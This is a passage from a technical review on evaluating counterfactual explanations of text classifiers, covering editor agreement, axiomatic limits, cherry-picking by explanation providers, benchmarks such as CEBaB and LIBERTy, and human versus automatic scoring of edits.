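Brughmans and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on 40 tabular data sets to find out how much choice the different explanations give someone who wants to hide or highlight a feature. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each data set. They then explained 200 predictions per classifier with each of ten counterfactual algorithms and two other explanation methods, which produced 192,000 explanations.

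For the average prediction, less than 0.4 percent of the features appeared in every counterfactual algorithm's answer. About 62 percent appeared in at least one answer for the random forests, and about 63 percent for the neural networks.

The first figure is less striking than it seems because a feature counts as avoidable unless every algorithm changes it. Two different one-feature answers, like those of DiCE and SEDC, are enough to reach 100 percent. The figure also treats each feature separately, but someone who wants to hide both sex and race needs a single answer that omits both. The second figure depends partly on how many features each answer changes. Algorithms that aim for realistic results covered 20 to 24 percentage points more features than those that aim only for closeness, according to Brughmans and colleagues because they change more features at a time.

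These results all come from tabular data. A table has a short, fixed list of columns, while a review may have 200 words, each with thousands of possible replacements. Editors therefore have more room to disagree on text, but sentiment often depends on a few words, which could lead them to change the same ones. The tabular percentages are a poor guide to how much editors would agree on text.

Brughmans and colleagues describe a study by Krishna and others that compared six methods for scoring the importance of features on text, tables and images, and found that they disagreed, especially for more complex models. Those methods score words but don't rewrite them. *NICE* (2021), which introduced the algorithm in the table above, cites a study by Ramon, Martens, Provost and Evgeniou that compared three counterfactual algorithms on "behavioral and textual data". Any study that runs several editors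 on the same texts, as McAleese and Keane did, already produces the edits needed to calculate overlap.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Editors can agree because they share a source of error. HotFlip and CLOSS, two of the editors that McAleese and Keane tested, both rely on the classifier's gradients and use beam search, which keeps the most promising partial edits at each step and extends them. McAleese and Keane gave both the same search settings and used the CLOSS developers' version of HotFlip.

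Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, so they can be a poor guide to the effect of swapping a word, and two editors that use them can both choose the same unimportant word. Editors built on the same language model, like the two versions of FIZLE, may similarly share its biases.

Agreement between two editors is stronger evidence when they err independently. Suppose an editor changes a given word 60 percent of the time if the classifier relies on it and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. If two editors err independently, both change the word in 36 percent of cases when the classifier relies on it and 1 percent when it doesn't, so their agreement favors reliance by 36 to 1. If they always choose the same words, their agreement favors reliance by only 6 to 1, the same as a change by one editor.

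It is better to test the word directly by restoring the original word, leaving the rest of the edit in place and running the classifier again. If the old label returns, the edit depended on that word, whether or not any other editor chose it.

Disagreement between explainers is not a reliable sign of error either. Goethals and colleagues note that a model's decision generally has no "true internal reason". DiCE's and SEDC's answers are both correct, and the applicant might prefer to hear both, since opening a bank account may be easier than finding other investments.

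Following earlier work, Brughmans and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. Developers debugging their own classifier benefit from seeing several valid edits, whereas a bank that has to explain a refusal can pick the edit that suits the bank. For an evaluator, the most informative disagreements are those where one valid edit contains another, because the larger edit then includes changes that were not needed to change the classifier's prediction.

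### Properties that no explainer can combine

Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that some desirable properties of an explainer are incompatible, so listing the properties a good explainer should have may not settle disagreements between explainers.

They assume a finite list of features, each with a finite number of possible values. Every combination of values counts as an input, and the classifier assigns each label to at least one input. An explanation is a set of feature values, and an explainer may return one, several or none. They define nine properties, or axioms:

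| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation. |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same label get the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values that the input has. |
| Coreness | It contains only values shared by all inputs with that label. |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing all the named values of the input, to anything else, always changes the label. |
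| Novelty | The explanation contains only values that the input lacks. |
| Strong Validity | Every input with the named values has a label different from the original one. |
| Weak Validity | Putting the named values into this input changes its label. |

No explainer can satisfy Success for all classifiers together with any of the following:

- Coreness and Non-Triviality
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
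- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Feasibility, Novelty and Non-Triviality
- Equivalence, Feasibility and Non-Triviality
- Equivalence, Novelty and Non-Triviality

Every conflict involves Success, the axiom that an explainer always returns an explanation. An explainer that never returns anything satisfies the other eight axioms, so the theorem is about what an explainer must give up to always return an explanation. Some conflicts follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, if one axiom allows an explanation to contain only values the input has and another allows only values it lacks, the explanation must be empty.

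The proof that Novelty and Strong Validity conflict uses a feature a that can be 0 or 1 and a feature b that can be 0, 1 or 2. The label is "yes" only when a = 0 and b = 1. The input a = 1, b = 1 gets "no". Setting a to 0 flips the label, but a = 0 alone doesn't guarantee a "yes", because the label is still "no" when b is 0 or 2. To satisfy Strong Validity, the explanation must also include b = 1, but that violates Novelty because the input already has b = 1.

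Text editors normally aim for Novelty and Weak Validity, which are compatible with Success. This means they name something new that changes the label of the particular text. Amgoud and Cooper show that explainers that look for the closest input with another label belong to this family and differ only in how they rank the candidates. Two of them can therefore return different edits and satisfy the same axioms. None of the nine axioms covers the size or fluency of an edit, so they can't be used to choose between "wooden" and "dreadful".

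The theorem does not fit text exactly. If each word position is a feature and the vocabulary is its list of values, the framework covers replacements but not insertions or deletions, which change the number of features. It also counts every string of words as an input, including nonsense, which makes Strong Validity very demanding. If the toy classifier's weights run from −3 to +3, an explanation must fix at least five words of a nine-word review at −3 to guarantee a negative label whatever the other words are. With only four fixed, the other five could outweigh them. A one-word edit guarantees the new label only if the other words stay the same.

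Amgoud and Cooper also analyze how hard it is to check explanations. With yes-or-no features and a classifier written as a known logical formula, checking that an edit flips the label is quick. Checking that no smaller edit does so is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is why the pooled shortest edit is useful for refuting a claim of minimality but can't confirm one.

### Picking a convenient explanation

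Providers can abuse the freedom to choose among valid edits. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking relative to a declared procedure, which consists of the models, the explanation methods and a scoring rule with a fixed way of breaking ties. The scoring rule ranks all the explanations those methods return for an input, with each random seed counted as a separate method. An explanation is cherry-picked if it is not ranked first. The definition assumes that the provider chose the procedure before seeing the results.

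In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a model refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. One counterfactual changes her income and her gender. Another raises her income by €1,000, makes her job permanent and adds one year to her age. The first is preferred if the rule is to change as few features as possible, but the second has the shorter straight-line distance after rescaling the features (1.025 against 1.044). A provider who sees both can then announce distance as the rule and give an explanation that doesn't mention gender, which Hinns and colleagues call *omittance*.

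A provider of text explanations could switch between word counts and embedding similarity in the same way. Ties make the explanation even easier to influence, because whoever writes the tie-breaking rule chooses between "wooden" and "dreadful", and so decides whether the explanation is about the acting or the plot.

Hinns and colleagues tested how much an auditor could detect, using census data, a random forest and DiCE. Their imagined provider avoids any explanation that mentions sex, relationship or marital status. In the case most favorable to the auditor, the auditor can rerun everything, with ten seeds for each person. When the declared rule was straight-line distance, the auditor found that some of the published explanations were not the best available. When the rule was the number of changed features, which often produces ties, the auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases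 but found problems in eight of the first 100.

Detection is harder when the auditor doesn't know the seeds. Hinns and colleagues varied the seeds for the model and for DiCE, and ran each version with and without the ban on sensitive features. In 25 of 100 matched pairs, the runs with the ban changed fewer features on average than those without it. DiCE stops at the first valid answer, so restricting the search can improve the result by chance. An auditor who looked only for unusually large edits would miss many of these cases.

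Hinns and colleagues prove that auditors who see only the explanations cannot detect cherry-picking if any model, method and scoring rule is possible. Most auditors know more than that. If the provider claims to use a linear model, for instance, a set of explanations that no linear model could produce shows that the claim is false. This check helps little with a large neural text classifier, which can produce a far wider range of behavior.

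One better explanation from the declared procedure is enough to prove cherry-picking, but ruling it out may require checking every candidate. A shorter edit from another editor shows that the published edit was larger than necessary, but it doesn't prove cherry-picking, because the provider's methods might never have found the shorter edit.

Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the scoring rule, seeds, settings and computing budget in advance. Rerunning the declared code then shows that it could have produced the published explanation, but doesn't rule out that the provider discarded other runs. Discarding runs would be especially easy with a prompted language model as the editor, because the provider can sample new edits from the same prompt until a convenient one appears.

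## Building tests in which the right answer is known

Human edits, feedback and pooled explainers can each show that an edit is too large, but not what the best edit would have been. Some researchers therefore build tests whose answers they can calculate. One way is to replace the question "which edit flips the label?" with "how much does changing this concept move the prediction?", which has a numerical answer once the changed text is given. Another is to keep the original question but allow so few inputs that a computer can check them all.

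### From flipping a label to moving a prediction

A *concept* here is a property of a text that people can name, such as the quality of the service in a restaurant review. The *individual concept effect* is the classifier's output on the text with that concept changed, minus its output on the original:

effect(x, c → c′) = g(x′) − g(x)

As before, g gives a score for each label, and x′ is the text after the concept has changed from c to c′. Take the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". Changing the service from bad to good might give "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". Suppose a classifier with three labels gives these probabilities:

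| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Service changed | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Effect | −0.25 | −0.20 | +0.45 |

This change flips the label from neutral to positive, but its effect would be informative even if it didn't. If making the restaurant quieter raised the positive score only from 0.25 to 0.28, an evaluator counting flips would record a failed edit, while one measuring effects would have a good explanation, that noise hardly influences this classifier. Averaging the effects over many texts gives the concept's overall influence.

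However, the effect of changing a concept also depends on the replacement wording. In the toy review "The plot was dull but the acting was superb", changing the acting from good to bad lowers the sum by 3 if "wooden" (−1) replaces "superb", and by 5 if "dreadful" (−3) does. The tests differ mainly in who or what chooses the wording.

### Changed texts written by people and by language models

For *CEBaB* (2022), human annotators edited restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable to change what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. Five annotators then gave every text a star rating, and others marked each concept as positive, negative or neutral. An evaluator runs the classifier on both versions of a review and treats the difference between its outputs as the reference effect.

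An explanation method has to estimate that effect without seeing the human edit. The benchmark measures the error in three ways: the straight-line distance between the two effects, the cosine distance (which compares only their directions), and the difference between their lengths. If a method estimates (−0.10, −0.10, +0.20) for the service example, the errors are 0.31, 0.00 and 0.31, because the estimate has the right direction but less than half the right length.

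Many popular explanation methods did badly, and a simple technique called *matching* beat all seven of the others tested. Matching estimates the effect of better service without editing the review. It finds another review with good service and the same food, ambiance and noise, and compares the classifier's outputs on the two.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, then had language models write the changed texts. They explained five classifiers of restaurant reviews and averaged the three errors over 24 concept changes. The second column below uses a single edit or match for each estimate, and the third averages ten.

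| Source of the changed text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, with a similarity measure trained for the purpose | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on the other concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| A random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

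Edits by language models scored far better than every kind of matching, and Gat and colleagues concluded that these edits were the best explanations available without access to the classifier's internals. The last row shows how much averaging helps by itself, since ten random reviews together score almost as well as the best single match.

A method is *order-faithful* if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger true average effect. Gat and colleagues also proved that methods that rely only on correlations in the data can get this order wrong. Explanations that approximate the counterfactual text are always order-faithful, provided that the approximate texts receive, on average, the same predictions as the true counterfactuals would. Whether a language model's edits meet that condition has to be tested.

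In Gat and colleagues' second benchmark, GPT-4 rewrote tweets as if someone of a different age, gender or job had written them, and these rewrites served as the reference. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the best matching method. This result could not settle whether ChatGPT's edits are better than matching because, as Gat and colleagues acknowledge, a language model had also written the reference texts.

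### LIBERTy's specified process

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit causal model to determine what the changed text says. The new benchmark contradicts the main result of the 2023 paper, which shares two of *LIBERTy*'s four authors.

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from the variables that cause it plus random noise. The benchmark produces a pair of texts as follows:

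1. The equations generate the concept values, starting with those that have no causes.
2. The program draws a persona (a few facts about the imaginary author) and a template that sets the structure of the text.
3. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes a text from the concept values, persona and template. It runs at temperature zero, which switches off random word choice.
4. To create the counterfactual, the program changes one concept but keeps the noise, persona and template. It recomputes every concept that depends on the changed one, and GPT-4o writes the text again.

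One dataset consists of personal statements by job applicants. Its equation for education, with the result limited to the range 0 to 3, is

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise)

where 0 stands for high school, 1 for a bachelor's degree, 2 for a master's and 3 for a doctorate. Take a white woman (race 2, gender 0) in the middle age group (1), with noise of 0.2. The equation gives 1.4, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. If the program makes her a man (gender 1) and keeps the noise, the result is 1.8, and the counterfactual applicant has a master's. A person asked to change only the gender would have left the degree alone.

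The reference effect is therefore the total effect of gender, including its effect through education. Toker and colleagues don't claim that the equations describe the real world. They argue that the equations don't have to, because an explanation only has to be true of the classifier.

| Dataset | Text | What the classifier predicts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview with a nurse | no violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 | 351 |
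| Disease detection | post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | applicant's personal statement | one of three quality ratings | 998 | 313 |

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3 (a network similar to BERT), T5 and the small language model Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 texts from each dataset. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o classified the texts from instructions alone.

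### Error distance and order-faithfulness

*Error distance* is the mean of CEBaB's three errors, so the estimate in the service example scores 0.21. Zero is perfect. Toker and colleagues also turn order-faithfulness into a score for individual texts. For two concept changes, they subtract one reference effect from the other, do the same with the estimated effects, and count how many entries have the same sign:

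order-faithfulness = (labels for which the two differences have the same sign) / (all labels)

Suppose the table below compares the service change with a change in noise.

| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of service | −0.25 | −0.20 | +0.45 |
| True effect of noise | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| True difference | −0.20 | −0.22 | +0.42 |
| Estimated effect of service | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.20 |
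| Estimated effect of noise | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Estimated difference | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.10 |

The signs agree for two of the three labels, so the score is 0.67. Guessing the signs at random would give about 0.5. The score doesn't depend on the size of the estimates, so it can be used with methods that rate importance on their own scale.

### How the methods ranked

Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the edits, from a prompt that named the concepts to hold fixed and those that might change as a result. The five matching methods differ in how they choose similar texts, and each averages over three matches. LEACE deletes a concept from the classifier's internal representation. Toker and colleagues could apply it only to the disease data and the three trained classifiers, so its row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

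| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Error, DeBERTa only | Error, GPT-4o only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, network trained on the classification task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
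| Matching, untrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | n/a |

The edits that ranked first on CEBaB now rank below every kind of matching, and their average order-faithfulness is no better than guessing. The average is low partly because the edits score only 0.10 for Llama-3.1 on the disease data. Random errors would be unlikely to produce so low a score, so many of the estimated differences may have been exactly zero. Without Llama-3.1, the edits average 0.54, which is still the lowest of the six methods that cover all three datasets.

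The leading method has an advantage on DeBERTa classifiers that doesn't carry over to others. It judges similarity with a DeBERTa network trained on the same task as the classifiers, so when the classifier is also DeBERTa, the explainer is close to a copy of it. Its error is 0.16 for DeBERTa and 0.48 for GPT-4o. For Llama-3.1, it barely beats the simpler kinds of matching. On GPT-4o's ratings of job applicants, Gemini's edits had the smallest error, at 0.43.

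Toker and colleagues also tested whether each method could rank concepts by overall influence. According to the reference effects, work experience, education and race had the most influence on GPT-4o's ratings of applicants. The leading matching method had age in the top three instead of race, and Gemini's edits had socioeconomic status instead, so an auditor using either explanation would not have seen race among the main influences.

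An evaluator can also use the same pairs to measure how strongly a classifier reacts to a concept, by adding up the absolute values of an effect (0.90 in the service example). Toker and colleagues found that the two models not trained on the task's data, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, reacted less to demographic concepts, and they suggest safety training as the cause. The figures are mixed. In the nurse interviews, Llama-3.1 scored between 0.21 and 0.23 for every concept, including the nurse's department, so it reacted weakly to all of them. GPT-4o scored 0.72 for race, higher than any of the trained classifiers.

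### Why edits by language models did worse here

According to Toker and colleagues, language models did well on CEBaB because they edit short reviews much as people do, by changing only a few words. Comparing model edits with human references therefore measures "how well models mimic human editing". On LIBERTy, an edit has to reflect the consequences of a change as the equations determine them, but a language model can rely only on its general assumptions.

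*CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, provides independent evidence that language models handle these consequences badly. It tested models on 2,377 short scenarios, and the leading models averaged 53.94 percent. In one scenario, a professor has noticed that the sky is always clear when he plays classical music on the way to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked for a version in which he had played the music, Gemini 3.1 Pro also made the sky clear, although music doesn't affect the weather.

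But LIBERTy's own results don't fit this explanation very well. Consequences matter least in the disease data, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other concept, so changing only the dizziness is correct. Yet Gemini's edits did worst on this dataset, with an error distance of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. Something other than missed consequences must account for much of the gap. One possibility is wording, since the trained classifiers learned from texts by GPT-4o, and Gemini may describe a mild symptom in words they had rarely seen.

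The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the edits. Matching averaged over three texts, while Gemini seems to have written only one edit per change. Toker and colleagues chose Gemini's prompt as the best of four, but another prompt scored better on both measures in their results (0.54 against 0.57 for error distance, and 0.58 against 0.54 for order-faithfulness). These differences are too small to reverse the ranking.

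The criticism of human references is partly right. CEBaB compares the classifier's outputs, so an edit worded quite differently from the human one can still score perfectly if it has the same effect on those outputs. But the most accurate editor on CEBaB was the T5 model trained on human edits, which gives the criticism some support.

The same criticism applies to LIBERTy. GPT-4o rewrites the whole text for each counterfactual, so incidental details change too. In one published pair, the only intended change is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement also mentions leading teams and increasing a brand's visibility. A classifier that rates applicants could easily respond to those claims, and the reference effect would include its response. Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the process that generates the text, which makes the effect exact by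 definition, but it is still not the effect of socioeconomic status alone.

In all three benchmarks, the winning method's texts come from the same kind of source as the reference texts. Edited texts won when people or GPT-4 had made the references by editing the originals, and matching, which retrieves complete texts, won when the same process had generated both those texts and the references. This suggests that the rankings depend on the source of the reference texts as well as on the quality of the explanations.

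### Inputs few enough to list

Mayne and colleagues have the language model classify every possible input, so they can look up the nearest one with the other label without using reference texts. The income data has 80 ages and 24 levels of education, so it takes 1,920 classifications. The house-price data has 1,600 combinations and the heart-disease data has 1,936.

They measure size by Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. Suppose the model predicts a low income for someone aged 25, and the nearest person predicted to have a high income is 29 with the same education. Ages run from 17 to 96 and education has a range of 23, so the distance is (4/79 + 0/23)/2 = 0.025. If the model instead proposes someone aged 40 with five more levels of education, the distance is (15/79 + 5/23)/2 = 0.204, about 0.18 more than the distance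 to the nearest person.

The models rarely found a smallest valid edit, and none did so for more than 32 percent of the inputs in any dataset. Asking for the smallest change usually helped, but on the income data it reduced the exact-match rate of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 19.7 to 4.2 percent.

Because the right answers were known, Mayne and colleagues could also investigate why the models failed:

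- **Unstable predictions.** They reworded the income question 50 times and repeated the classifications with Llama-3.3-70B. Of the edits that had originally failed to flip the label, 91.4 percent failed under every wording, so unstable predictions explain few of the failures.
- **Trouble with the distance.** When they showed the models four inputs and asked which was closest to a fifth, accuracy ranged from 58 percent for Gemma 2 to 100 percent for o3. This may explain some errors by the weaker models, but not o3's.
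- **No prediction of their own answers.** In 30 reasoning transcripts, the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model compared distances correctly but treated the classifier as some other system. It never considered what it would itself answer. Instructions to do so raised validity on house prices only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

The failure also occurred with all four distances used to measure the size of a change. Llama-3.3-70B flipped every house-price label when it could make any change, but only 12 to 15 percent when asked for the smallest one.

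### How far the results carry over to free text

Mayne and colleagues expect models that fail with four features to do worse with more. That is plausible for inputs where every feature matters, but free text also offers more ways to succeed. The toy review has many one-word edits that flip its label, and an editor needs to find only one. The size of the excess doesn't carry over to free text, since o3's average varied about threefold across the three small datasets. Their results show that a language model's ability to flip its own label is no evidence that it can identify the smallest change that would do so.

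An evaluator could bring the method closer to text by using reviews with fixed wording and a few open slots. Six slots with five permitted words each give 15,625 reviews, few enough to classify in full. The evaluator could then restrict an editor to those words and compare its edits with the true smallest ones. The evaluator could also use these reviews to check how closely scores that require less computation, such as inconsistency, track the real excess. Neither Mayne and colleagues nor Toker and colleagues ran such a test.

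LIBERTy comes closer to ordinary text, with passages of more than 300 words, but Toker and colleagues acknowledge that all its texts are synthetic. Thirteen annotators rated a sample 4.85 out of 5 for fluency and could find or infer 94.2 percent of the concept values. For the job applicants, the figure was only 84.7 percent. If a statement doesn't express a concept, changing the concept's value may alter the text in unrelated ways.

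The trained classifiers also differ from those in ordinary use because they learned from only 1,500 texts, written by the same generator. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 were not trained on those texts, so they are better guides to how the methods would perform elsewhere, and the methods perform much more similarly when explaining these two models. Toker and colleagues defend synthetic text because more and more real text comes from language models. LIBERTy's ranking is therefore more relevant to a company screening machine-written applications than to one classifying film reviews written by people.

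Concept effects also can't replace label-changing edits for finding out what a classifier relies on, because the evaluator has to list the concepts in advance. MiCE's edit of a rating from 7/10 to 4/10 showed that the classifier relied on the number, which a list of concepts such as plot, acting and music would have missed.

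## Checking automatic scores against human readers

Answers can be calculated only for texts built for the purpose. For ordinary text, an evaluator can ask people either to rate an edit, usually for fluency and plausibility, or to use the edit to predict how the classifier will label a new text.

### Rating an edit or using it

Human ratings are the natural check on perplexity as a measure of fluency. But raters see the texts and not the classifier, so their ratings don't measure whether an edit is faithful to it. Readers would probably rate MiCE's edit from 7/10 to 4/10 as fluent but implausible, although it is a good explanation. An editor that writes good prose without using the classifier could get high ratings for both fluency and plausibility.

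In a prediction test, readers see a text and its predicted label, then guess the classifier's label for a new text. They do this with and without an explanation, and the score is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The toy classifier labels the review "The plot was dull but the acting was superb" positive. One reader learns that replacing "superb" with "wooden" makes it negative, and another learns that replacing it with "fine" does. Both then predict the label when the acting is "decent" (+0.5). The first reader will probably guess positive, because "decent" is praise. The second has seen that mild praise isn't enough and will probably guess negative, which is correct. A prediction test can therefore distinguish the two edits, even though both flip the label at an edit distance of 1 and so score the same on flip rate and edit distance.

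In a prediction test, readers who simply judge the sentiment of each review will predict an accurate sentiment classifier's outputs well without any explanation, so the new texts must include some that the classifier labels differently than most readers would. Even a large improvement in their predictions shows only that the explanation helps readers predict the outputs on those texts, not that it describes how the classifier produced them.

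In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues call their user study a "simulatability test", but participants chose the label that best fitted each edited text instead of predicting a classifier's output. The study therefore belongs with the ratings.

### Edited sentences from the Federal Reserve

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, compared automatic scores with ratings in a field that has no reference edits. Their classifier, a RoBERTa network, labels sentences from the US Federal Reserve's speeches, minutes and press conferences as hawkish (pointing to tighter monetary policy), dovish (looser) or neutral. They gave each of 494 test sentences a random target label and ran three editors:

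- Polyjuice, which doesn't consult the classifier.
- PPLM, which shifts a language model's internal representation of the sentence toward the target label while keeping the text probable under GPT-2.
- RELITC, which masks the words that matter most to the classifier and fills the gaps one by one, with the target label as a guide.

Each editor wrote five candidates per sentence. If any reached the target, Dobiczek and colleagues kept the one with the highest classifier score; otherwise, they picked one at random.

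Native English speakers then rated the fluency of edits to 100 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Each sentence had an edit from each of three editors, and each edit received five ratings, for a total of 1,500 ratings. Central-bank employees rated the edits to five of those sentences for both fluency and plausibility. The three automatic scores in the table cover the whole test set, and edit distance is normalized.

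| | PPLM | Polyjuice | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target label | 51% | 34% | 74% |
| Edit distance | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Perplexity | 37.0 | 91.0 | 100.9 |
| Fluency, non-experts, 100 sentences | 2.86 | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Fluency, non-experts, the experts' five sentences | 2.48 | 3.44 | 3.96 |
| Fluency, experts | 2.26 | 3.45 | 3.90 |
| Plausibility, experts | 1.83 | 2.45 | 2.12 |

Perplexity ranks the three editors in the opposite order to the readers. The evidence for this disagreement is stronger for PPLM. Non-experts rated it more than half a point below the other two, but it still had by far the lowest (best) perplexity when Dobiczek and colleagues recalculated the scores with two other language models. Non-experts rated RELITC only 0.03 above Polyjuice on the 100 sentences, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.9, so the two are effectively tied. RELITC happened to do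 much better on the five sentences that the experts saw.

Individual edits show the same weak relationship. Non-experts' fluency ratings had a correlation of −0.06 with perplexity and −0.21 with edit distance, so edit distance accounts for about 4 percent of their variation. For the experts, the correlations were 0.12 with perplexity and −0.56 with edit distance. Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that many of the usual automatic scores do not reliably indicate an edit's quality.

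The figure for perplexity may understate how closely it follows readers' judgments. It is a Pearson correlation, which is sensitive to extreme values. Polyjuice's perplexities average 91 with a standard deviation of 172, so a few extreme values could hide a relationship among the rest. A rank correlation would have been a fairer test.

The correlation between edit distance and human ratings may be overstated because it pools the three editors. PPLM makes the largest edits, but it also stops at a fixed length, often mid-sentence, and raters were instructed to mark down unfinished sentences. Some of the correlation could therefore come from PPLM's cutoff rather than the size of its edits. Calculating the correlation separately for each editor would show how much.

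The experts' correlation of −0.56 was calculated from 15 edits. If the edits were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.83 to −0.07, but the real uncertainty is greater because they come from only five sentences. The agreement between experts and non-experts on fluency is more convincing. Their average scores for the same edits differ by at most 0.22, which suggests that an evaluator doesn't need specialists to judge fluency.

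Specialist readers matter for judging plausibility. They rated all three editors below 3, the point the scale calls "sufficient", and none of the automatic scores correlated significantly with their ratings. Polyjuice was rated highest, although it reached the target least often. The experts' comments suggest why, since they criticized Polyjuice mostly for irrelevant changes, but RELITC for introducing financial terms that were wrong or contradicted the rest of the sentence. For example, to make a neutral statement about robust economic growth dovish, RELITC wrote that "the impact of the response is still robust", and the experts couldn't tell what this was supposed to signal.

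Keeping the best of five candidates gives a larger advantage to editors whose outputs vary more, even though every editor gets the same number of candidates. Dobiczek and colleagues accept that this rule raises the flip rate, but argue that it treats all the editors alike. The rule also makes the reported success rate higher than the rate for a single attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of reaching the target, Polyjuice's 34 percent would correspond to about 8 percent per attempt. And because the rule selects for the classifier's confidence, the ratings don't show how readers would have rated each editor's most fluent or smallest successful edit.

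### Why larger edits did well in CEval

Readers of the central-bank sentences tended to prefer smaller edits. This differs from the result in CEval, where Nguyen and colleagues compared edits of film reviews. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute the difference to the specialist domain and suggest that a wider range of simple changes may seem plausible in everyday writing.

Another possible explanation is the type of editor. In CEval's results, Llama-2 made the largest successful edits but had the highest text quality. Among the other editors, quality tends to fall as edits grow, much as fluency does for the central-bank sentences. Llama-2 is the only general language model CEval compares, and it can rewrite a passage at length without spoiling it. None of the three editors that people rated in the central-bank study is comparable. Dobiczek and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as an editor on 25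 sentences. It reached the target 88 percent of the time, with edits about twice as large as RELITC's (0.29 against 0.13), and they describe the results as seemingly the best written of all. They report no human ratings of these edits. Such ratings could have shown whether the domain or the type of editor explains the difference from CEval.

The GPT-4o edits also show why good writing is weak evidence of faithfulness. GPT-4o received example sentences but no information from the classifier, so its edits reflect what GPT-4o would classify as dovish. It still had the highest score on the study's automatic measure of faithfulness. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute this to the measure, which depends heavily on how often an edit reaches its target, and doubt that such an editor would produce useful explanations.

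The two studies also had different kinds of raters. People judged the central-bank sentences, while GPT-3.5 judged the film reviews.

### Language models as judges of edits

Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because human ratings are slow and expensive, and because earlier research had found that language models could replace people in judging text quality. Counterfactual edits are harder to judge because the judge may also have to decide whether a text fits its new label. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) tested this with mislabeled edits and found that the language models were strongly biased toward agreeing with whatever label came with the text. GPT-4 was less biased than the others.

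An evaluator could easily trigger this bias by telling the judge that a review "has been rewritten to be negative" and asking how well the rewrite works. The judge may then approve edits that still read as positive. Hiding the target and having the judge name the label is safer. If the prompt has to include the target, the evaluator can mix in some edits with deliberately wrong labels and report how many the judge accepts.

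GPT-4's scores also correlated well with automatic metrics. This is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems, because GPT-4 may make the same errors as the metrics. When perplexity differs from readers' judgments of fluency, as it did on the central-bank sentences, a correlation with perplexity doesn't show that GPT-4 judges fluency well. Its scores need to be compared with people's ratings of the same edits.

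Agreeing with a supplied label is different from favoring one's own writing. In CEval, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B both preferred Llama-2's text to human edits. Neither had written that text, so self-preference can't explain the result, but a general preference for machine-written prose could. To test for self-preference, an evaluator could have several models rate their own and each other's edits, and collect human ratings of the same edits. A model favors itself if its ratings exceed the human ratings by more for its own edits than for the other models' edits.

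### Predicting a model's answers

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, by Hong and Roth, reports a prediction test with a different kind of explanation. Language models answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a collection of 2,780 questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models explained their answers in prose, either by reasoning step by step or by justifying the answer afterwards. The counterfactuals in this study are altered versions of each question, and the reader has to predict the model's answers to them.

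Hong and Roth made seven sets of altered questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each wrote one set. The other four sets followed linguistic rules: reversing an assumption behind the question, adding background facts, substituting a related word, and strengthening or weakening a word such as "all" or "some".

Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered versions of 50 questions. In the first phase, they saw the original question and GPT-4's answer to it. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of that answer. The instructions stressed that they should guess the model's answer, not give their own opinion, and they had to guess even when they had no idea.

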